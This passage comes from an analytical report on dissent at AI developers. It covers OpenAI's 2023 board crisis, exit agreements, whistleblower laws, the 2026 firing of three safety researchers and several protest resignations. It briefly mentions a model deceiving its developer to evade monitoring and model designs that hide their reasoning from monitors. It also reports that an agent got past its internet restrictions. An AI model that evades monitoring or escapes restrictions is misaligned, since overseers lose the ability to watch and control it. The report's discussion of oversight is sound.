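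Still, a good explanation might not have been enough, because the board had so few allies. It appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend its decision. In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said Murati had held back until she knew which way the wind was blowing, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This is a little unfair to Murati, who said she had supported Altman's return because the board hadn't followed a trustworthy process. According to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever also misjudged the staff. He told the lawyers he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, though he worked with them, unlike the independent directors.

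After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still outnumbered him and could in principle have held out. But they couldn't order researchers to keep working, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. The formal model of exit by Clark, Golder and Golder fits this case well, because OpenAI could hardly function without its staff, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing much. Anyone planning to dismiss a chief executive should therefore work out which people and suppliers the company can't do without, and what each of them is likely to do immediately afterwards.

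Sutskever defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have stopped the directors if he had known. He may have been right. Altman had been discussing Toner's removal weeks earlier, and if he had replaced one of the four with an ally, the board would have been tied. The directors couldn't have consulted hundreds of employees, or perhaps even Nadella, without a serious risk that Altman would find out.

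But the need for secrecy ended when Sutskever told Altman the news, and it doesn't explain why the directors were so unprepared for the next hour. They could have drafted answers to the obvious questions and arranged to brief Nadella and the senior researchers immediately. They could also have suspended Altman while a law firm investigated. A suspension would have given him time to rally his supporters, but he did that anyway, and staff would have found it harder to object to an inquiry than to an unexplained dismissal. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

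The board's lack of support best explains its defeat, because acting without support would have been dangerous even if the directors had tested their evidence and published their reasons. Their silence then made a difficult position hopeless. Secrecy limited what they could do about either problem before the vote, but they could have prepared more than they did.

### What the episode changed

OpenAI's new board adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, created new committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Someone in Murati's position could use the hotline to report concerns without passing screenshots to a director. But whoever receives a report still has to investigate it, which Sutskever did not do.

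The board also became larger, so a future dissenter would have to persuade more colleagues than Sutskever did. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The three who joined in March 2024 came mainly from business, law and philanthropy. They knew a lot about running large organisations, which could have helped the old board in November but doesn't help much in judging a safety test.

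Microsoft had some influence over who joined the board, although it had no vote. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. But the board had just seen how much Microsoft could do in a weekend, which would have made his views hard to ignore.

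Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic firing. She is probably right, though the events of 2023 also showed that employees can defeat a board if nearly all of them act together and have other jobs waiting. In theory, they could also threaten to quit to stop a dangerous release. That would be harder to organise, because the 2023 letter helped protect the value of their shares, while a fight over a release might reduce it.

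The current Safety and Security Committee can halt a single release, so directors can act on a safety concern without removing the chief executive. Managers are more likely to accept a delay than the loss of their boss, and staff are less likely to revolt over a delay. But the committee still has to rely on managers for much of its information, so it could face the same problem that led the old board to dismiss Altman.

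## Legal protection, confidentiality and dismissal

Directors who can't rely on their managers need employees to tell them what is going on. OpenAI's old board, for example, learned from Mira Murati's screenshots. An employee who informs the board risks breaking a contract and losing their job. The law now offers some protection against both risks, but only for certain people and certain kinds of warning.

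### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI developers use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from revealing company secrets. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with public facts. In spring 2024 OpenAI still asked departing employees to sign one. Anyone who refused, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that could be worth millions of dollars.

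Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April. He wrote that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign the agreement, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

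Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also left him free to talk about the agreement. Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, reported that the contract forbade people who signed it even to acknowledge that it existed, so they couldn't warn anyone about it. Kokotajlo said publicly that he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, though he may not have read everything he signed. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed the agreement. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

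OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Some former employees may therefore still be barred from criticising the company.

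Kokotajlo won without going to court. Sayidali and colleagues think the law would have given him little help, and press coverage helped him more. OpenAI competes for researchers who can easily work elsewhere, and few of them would want to join a company that might use their pay as leverage when they left. OpenAI could also drop the clause easily because it had nothing to do with any product.

### The Right to Warn letter

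On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism by withholding vested pay. It also asked them to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

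The signatories' last and most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. But under the letter's wording, the employee would often be the one to decide whether the process had failed, and may not know what the company did in response. The signatories answered that existing agreements let them raise their concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

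The letter also noted that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

### What a company can fairly keep secret

Companies have good reasons to refuse the letter's last request. A memo about weak monitoring could help an attacker, and AI developers face serious attackers. Free Press Journal reported that police arrested a man in September 2026 for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

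Model designs are also valuable trade secrets, and protecting them can serve safety. If a company finds a design that makes models more capable but harder to monitor, a researcher who leaks it in protest might lead competitors to copy it, causing the race the researcher was trying to prevent.

Secrecy can also help dissenters, because people write more bluntly when they expect only colleagues to read their words. If a harsh memo about a model ends up in a newspaper, the next person to write one will probably soften it, and managers will learn less from it.

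However, these reasons support confidentiality agreements much better than non-disparagement agreements, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write whistleblower rules for advanced AI companies. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to cause it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

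LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, points out that this group could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team. A court may have to decide who is included.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. FindLaw's copy of the definition requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

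LawAI criticises this threshold because the risks of new AI systems are hard to calculate. An employee who expected 49 deaths wouldn't qualify for protection, and neither would one who expected hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York, by contrast, protects workers who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

Protection is much wider for reporting lawbreaking. Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee can report a violation, including a violation of SB 53 itself. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. So a researcher who isn't sure they count as a covered employee is safer reporting a broken commitment, if there is one, than arguing about how many people a model might kill.

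Whether SB 53 protects a disclosure depends on both its content and who receives it. The law protects covered employees who go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone above them in the company, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

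Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the person who reported every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This would help a director who suspects that managers are filtering the board papers.

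A company may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people knew the facts, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but can sue over retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Someone who reported an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

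An employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. It can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees.

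The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, while other breaches of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the company might have to hand over internal messages in which managers discussed the dismissal.

A case from OpenAI shows how uncertain legal protection can be. According to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had gone to the right people under SB 53, but if OpenAI had fired them, they might have had to convince a court that they had reasonably feared a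 disaster on the scale the law requires.

### Breaches of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders and board members. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI thinks the lack of such protection in SB 53 could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

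Since August 2, 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. People can report these breaches inside the company or directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It does so if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had other grounds. A confidentiality agreement can't override these rights if the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

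The report must still concern a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger could be a breach. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and many disputes at AI companies concern work at that stage.

Geography is probably a bigger obstacle. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but a European court may be unable to undo a dismissal under a Californian contract. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, so most staff there depend on British law. The directive is most useful to the minority of these companies' staff who work in EU cities such as Dublin or Paris.

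### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several of these gaps, but Congress hasn't passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law.

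This standard doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used it for decades to protect government workers, and that courts haven't required those workers to predict a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration, where the public would be unlikely to hear about them.

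According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Sayidali and colleagues instead say the protection for contractors comes from a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

Neither route had succeeded by early November. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 organisations had earlier urged the Senate's health and labour committee, which is responsible for the bill, to support it.

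The defence bill stalled for unrelated reasons. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Senate Democrats refused in July to begin debating it, citing military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in early January 2027, the whistleblower bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has sponsors in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily prevent it from passing.

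### Who is left out

| | SB 53 and California's general law | EU directive | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher | Yes for lawbreaking; for catastrophic danger, only if their job includes dealing with such risks | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, even if the danger breaks no law |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Council member | No | Probably, if the role counts as work | Only if the role counts as contract work |
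| Director | No | Yes | Only if they are also an employee or contractor |

California deliberately excluded contractors. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the changes that narrowed the bill. AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to discover a danger have no protection when they report it.

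SB 53 would not have protected a member of OpenAI's well-being council who took the council's warning about adult mode to the attorney general. Advisers aren't employees, and emotional dependence on a chatbot is not one of the catastrophic risks that the law recognises. The member would have had to rely on the wording of their own agreement with OpenAI, which is another reason for advisers to negotiate it before they join.

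Directors probably need the protection less, because their usual punishment is losing their board seat, and whistleblower law is poorly suited to restoring it. Outside evaluators are more exposed. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation even when they help a government investigation, and a developer could punish an evaluator by not renewing its access.

### What company policies add

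OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy sets out ways to report and forbids retaliation. Like Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of its safety policy, it mainly helps people who want to raise concerns inside the company or with government.

Safety researchers also spend much of their time talking to outside experts, and it can be hard to tell a normal working conversation from a leak. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Employees who are unsure can share anything outside the listed categories with METR. Earlier that month, OpenAI had dismissed three people in a dispute over the line between working conversations and leaks.

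### The dismissals of October 1, 2026

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wanted AI companies to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning. The fullest account of their dismissal is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

In the summer of 2026, some AI workers were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to use such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI messaging channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.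 He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

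On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with him had disappearing messages turned on.

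About a week later, on October 1, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on October 8, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to The Information. They said the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits on models that people can't monitor. They also said that they had followed the working norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contact while the Hugging Face investigation was under way.

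In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages continued to appear in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

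OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express published in full. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. They also wrote that they had championed the three researchers' voices and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. They didn't describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

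OpenAI's other statements added little detail. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

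### What remains unproved

Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider. The source of The Information's article is unknown. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

It is just as difficult to prove that OpenAI fired the three for their views. They were prominent critics, but OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism before firing them. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a way to slow AI development, and OpenAI evidently didn't fire them all. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written on X before his dismissal, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was happy to be allowed to say so.

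On the other hand, few of those other critics had been pressing so hard for outsiders to see more. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally, without specifying what he had allegedly told METR or when. A company with a solid case could give more detail in writing, at least to the person it is dismissing. OpenAI may have been cautious because of an earlier case. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI ended up looking worse because it had told Aschenbrenner exactly what it accused him of.

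Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because it found them troublesome. SB 53's burden of proof suits this kind of case, because if the three showed that protected reports had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt wouldn't count as protected reports, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. Their warnings to managers about monitorability might count, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was grave enough.

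Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could act sooner by asking for the investigators' file and any record of Balesni's authorisation. They could then tell staff whether the evidence supported the company's account, without having to publish what they found.

Since October, the main attempt to get answers has come from Congress. Constantin reports that on October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13, and no reply has become public. As members of the minority, they couldn't compel one, but their party takes control of the House in January.

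The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. They also feared that their former coworkers would keep quiet, which is harder to check. The three researchers are not neutral, but it would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI had become more careful.

### What clear rules would have settled

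Written rules on outside contact could have prevented much of this dispute. They would need to specify which subjects staff can discuss with an evaluator, which apps they can use, and who can approve exceptions. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. These protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also erase evidence that might clear an employee suspected of leaking. If OpenAI had told staff to use its own messaging system for all contact with METR, Korbak would have known what was forbidden and investigators would have had a full record.

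Even under Anthropic's policy, which withholds model architectures from METR, Balesni and the company could have disagreed about whether a version of his architecture proposal without secrets still revealed too much. Written approval of the exact text would have avoided that argument. In Wang's case, OpenAI needed a more ordinary rule, that delegated access to someone's email expires unless the owner renews it.

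Until a company has such rules, employees can partly protect themselves by getting written permission before they speak to an outsider. That record usually stays on the company's systems, which they can't access after a dismissal, and taking copies of confidential documents home could be grounds for firing them. A short email that confirms who approved the conversation, without any technical detail, is safer to keep if company policy allows it. Employees would also benefit from seeing an employment lawyer before a dispute starts, because under SB 53 whether a warning is protected can depend on who receives it.

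## Going public: resignations and open letters

A company can dismiss an employee for talking to outsiders, but it has much less power over someone who has already resigned. Several researchers have left AI developers in recent years and told the public why. Others have signed open letters instead, which lets them keep their jobs and their access.

### What a resignation gains and gives up

Leaving usually costs employees money, which makes their warnings easier to believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 was persuasive for the same reason. Axios points out that, unlike Coxon, other researchers, particularly at Google,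 resigned over safety only after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. The sacrifice can also be smaller than it looks, because a well-known researcher can usually find another well-paid job within weeks.

A resignation also attracts news coverage that the same person would not get by complaining as an employee. This advantage shrinks as more people resign in protest. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, he admitted that doing so had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint.

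People who leave no longer have to fear dismissal, but their confidentiality agreements still bind them. Describing the mood inside a company is safer for them than describing the contents of a test report, which may be why so many resignation letters give few examples. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

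In exchange, dissenters lose their access. They no longer see test results or have a say in the next decision, and what they know soon goes out of date. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches. Whoever writes the next one may be less willing to argue with an executive over an awkward sentence.

### Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. On May 17 he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more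 of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generation of models.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team, and on May 28 it announced the Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations. It is unclear how much Leike's posts, published eleven days earlier, influenced that decision, because OpenAI was also dealing with Sutskever's departure and the scandal over its exit agreements, and it had just begun training its next major model. Also on May 28, Leike said that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same research.

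Leike had a strong complaint because OpenAI had promised his team a specific share of its computing power, one fifth, and anyone could ask the company how much the team had received. Former colleagues later told journalists that the team never got that much.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't name a decision he opposed or ask Anthropic to do anything, and he said he hoped to study poetry. Sharma may not have wanted to start a campaign, and he had no duty to. But his letter gave Anthropic nothing specific to answer. Later that month the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to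 The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Readers of Sharma's letter couldn't tell whether this change was part of what worried him.

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same day, objected specifically to the advertising that the company had just begun to test in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had revealed. She didn't think all advertising was wrong. She suggested that businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else, or that an independent body with binding powers could oversee how OpenAI used personal data.

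OpenAI continued with the ads. It had said that they would help pay for people who couldn't afford a subscription, wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers, and wouldn't let advertisers see conversations. Hitzig expected the company to keep these promises at first but feared that it would weaken them as revenue grew. Her request was clear and modest, but meeting it would have cost OpenAI money, and she had already given up any chance to argue about the details from inside. Her essay may still be useful later, because anyone can compare future changes to the ads with her predictions.

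### Jacob Coxon and the calls for a slowdown

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and, from May 2026, at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, before he left he raised his concerns privately with his bosses and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". He also met Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was the right decision.

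Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, September 8. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He hoped that American developers would agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

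The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. This is partly fair, since Coxon was mostly addressing developers and researchers, and an ordinary reader can't negotiate a pacing agreement. But he asked for much more than Sharma did.

Coxon's warning was easy to discount because he had only just joined Anthropic, wasn't a safety specialist, and hadn't caught the company doing anything wrong. Two colleagues who stayed made up for much of this the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was "correct" that people there believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the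 more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning spread so widely when earlier ones hadn't. The endorsements are probably a large part of the reason. A company can often describe a former employee as disgruntled or out of touch, but that is awkward when the person who runs its alignment research agrees with them.

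But the two endorsed less than some readers assumed. Hubinger agreed about the danger but said that Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither joined Coxon in calling Anthropic irresponsible, and neither resigned.

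On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Altman promised the same, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also approved. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

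The executives or their companies had already said most of what they said that Saturday, so the 27-year-old may have changed the industry's policy in those four days less than it appears. In early June, one of Anthropic's co-founders had written that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, Semafor reported. In late July, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. On September 6, two days before Coxon left, Sloan (2026) was already writing about a consensus in *Pacing consensus*. He quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies shared safety standards.

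Amodei said he had become convinced "over the last few months", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). His 3,800-word essay contained a three-part plan. He could have written it in four days, but it seems more likely that he had been working on parts of it for some time.

Jon Benton had left Anthropic over safety about two weeks before Coxon that summer, but far fewer people noticed. He accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" (Rishabh Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

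Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing, and how quickly rivals endorsed it, more than its content. More than 100 million people were reading that these companies were gambling with their lives, so any of the four executives would have been uncomfortable staying silent.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us", but to an industry that was moving too fast, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* This is a generous reading, because Coxon's thread said "Neither company is acting responsibly", although Coxon did think that Anthropic understood the risks better than OpenAI. Amodei's response also made the resignation an argument for his own proposals. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* notes that some critics think those proposals would protect Anthropic from smaller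 competitors. A dissenter who hears the chief executive agree should therefore check what the company is promising.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators more access since then, which is useful but isn't what Coxon asked for. The executives agreed that the industry should slow down, but not on how far or when. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It paused training of its most capable models later in September, but it did so because an agent had got past its internet restrictions.

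The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. They did so only four days after Coxon's post, but the same article says the resignation "reignited" the push for a federal law, so the senators must have been building on earlier efforts. President Trump called worries about AI a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

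On October 5, Coxon testified before New York's city council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the proposals under discussion included a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, outside validation before some systems could operate in the city, and giving whistleblowers a share of the fines companies pay. Coxon said a kill switch might help in the short term but the city couldn't rely on it for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them.

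The hearing gave Coxon a public setting in which companies had to respond, which he could hardly have had as an employee. Menin asked the company representatives how they quantified the worst risks. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 or 20 percent, because neither was acceptable. She said developers should train only models for which they could make an "extremely strong case" that humans would stay in control. Staff at OpenAI can now quote that standard to the people who approve safety cases.

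### David Robinson's complaint about culture

Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in The Atlantic, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". As Mint summarises it, he argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next and relied on "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose. He thought humility doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. He asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Before anyone built significantly more capable systems, he also wanted new science to ensure that models would make safe choices when nobody was looking.

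OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had indeed held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before. But OpenAI listed things it was already doing and didn't address Robinson's claim about the company's habits of mind, which are hard to change through a policy because it would be difficult to enforce.

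Robinson's first request partly matched work OpenAI had already begun in September, when it published guidelines for safety cases, a method that aviation and nuclear power have used for decades. He should not be credited with that work. Altman had also promised evaluators more access before Robinson left, so the company's November agreements with outside assessors should not be counted as a concession to him. His request will look more successful if OpenAI now hires engineers from aviation and nuclear power and lets them delay a launch.

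Robinson might have done better with a narrower demand. He was in charge of the safety reports and could have asked OpenAI to let their authors publish disagreements, or to set a minimum time between the last test and the launch. Outsiders could easily have checked either commitment without OpenAI revealing any secrets.

### Letters from people who stay

Employees who sign an open letter with thousands of signatures each risk less than someone who resigns, because the company can't sensibly fire them all. They also stay at the company, where they can see whether managers keep their word. The company, in turn, learns how many people it might lose.

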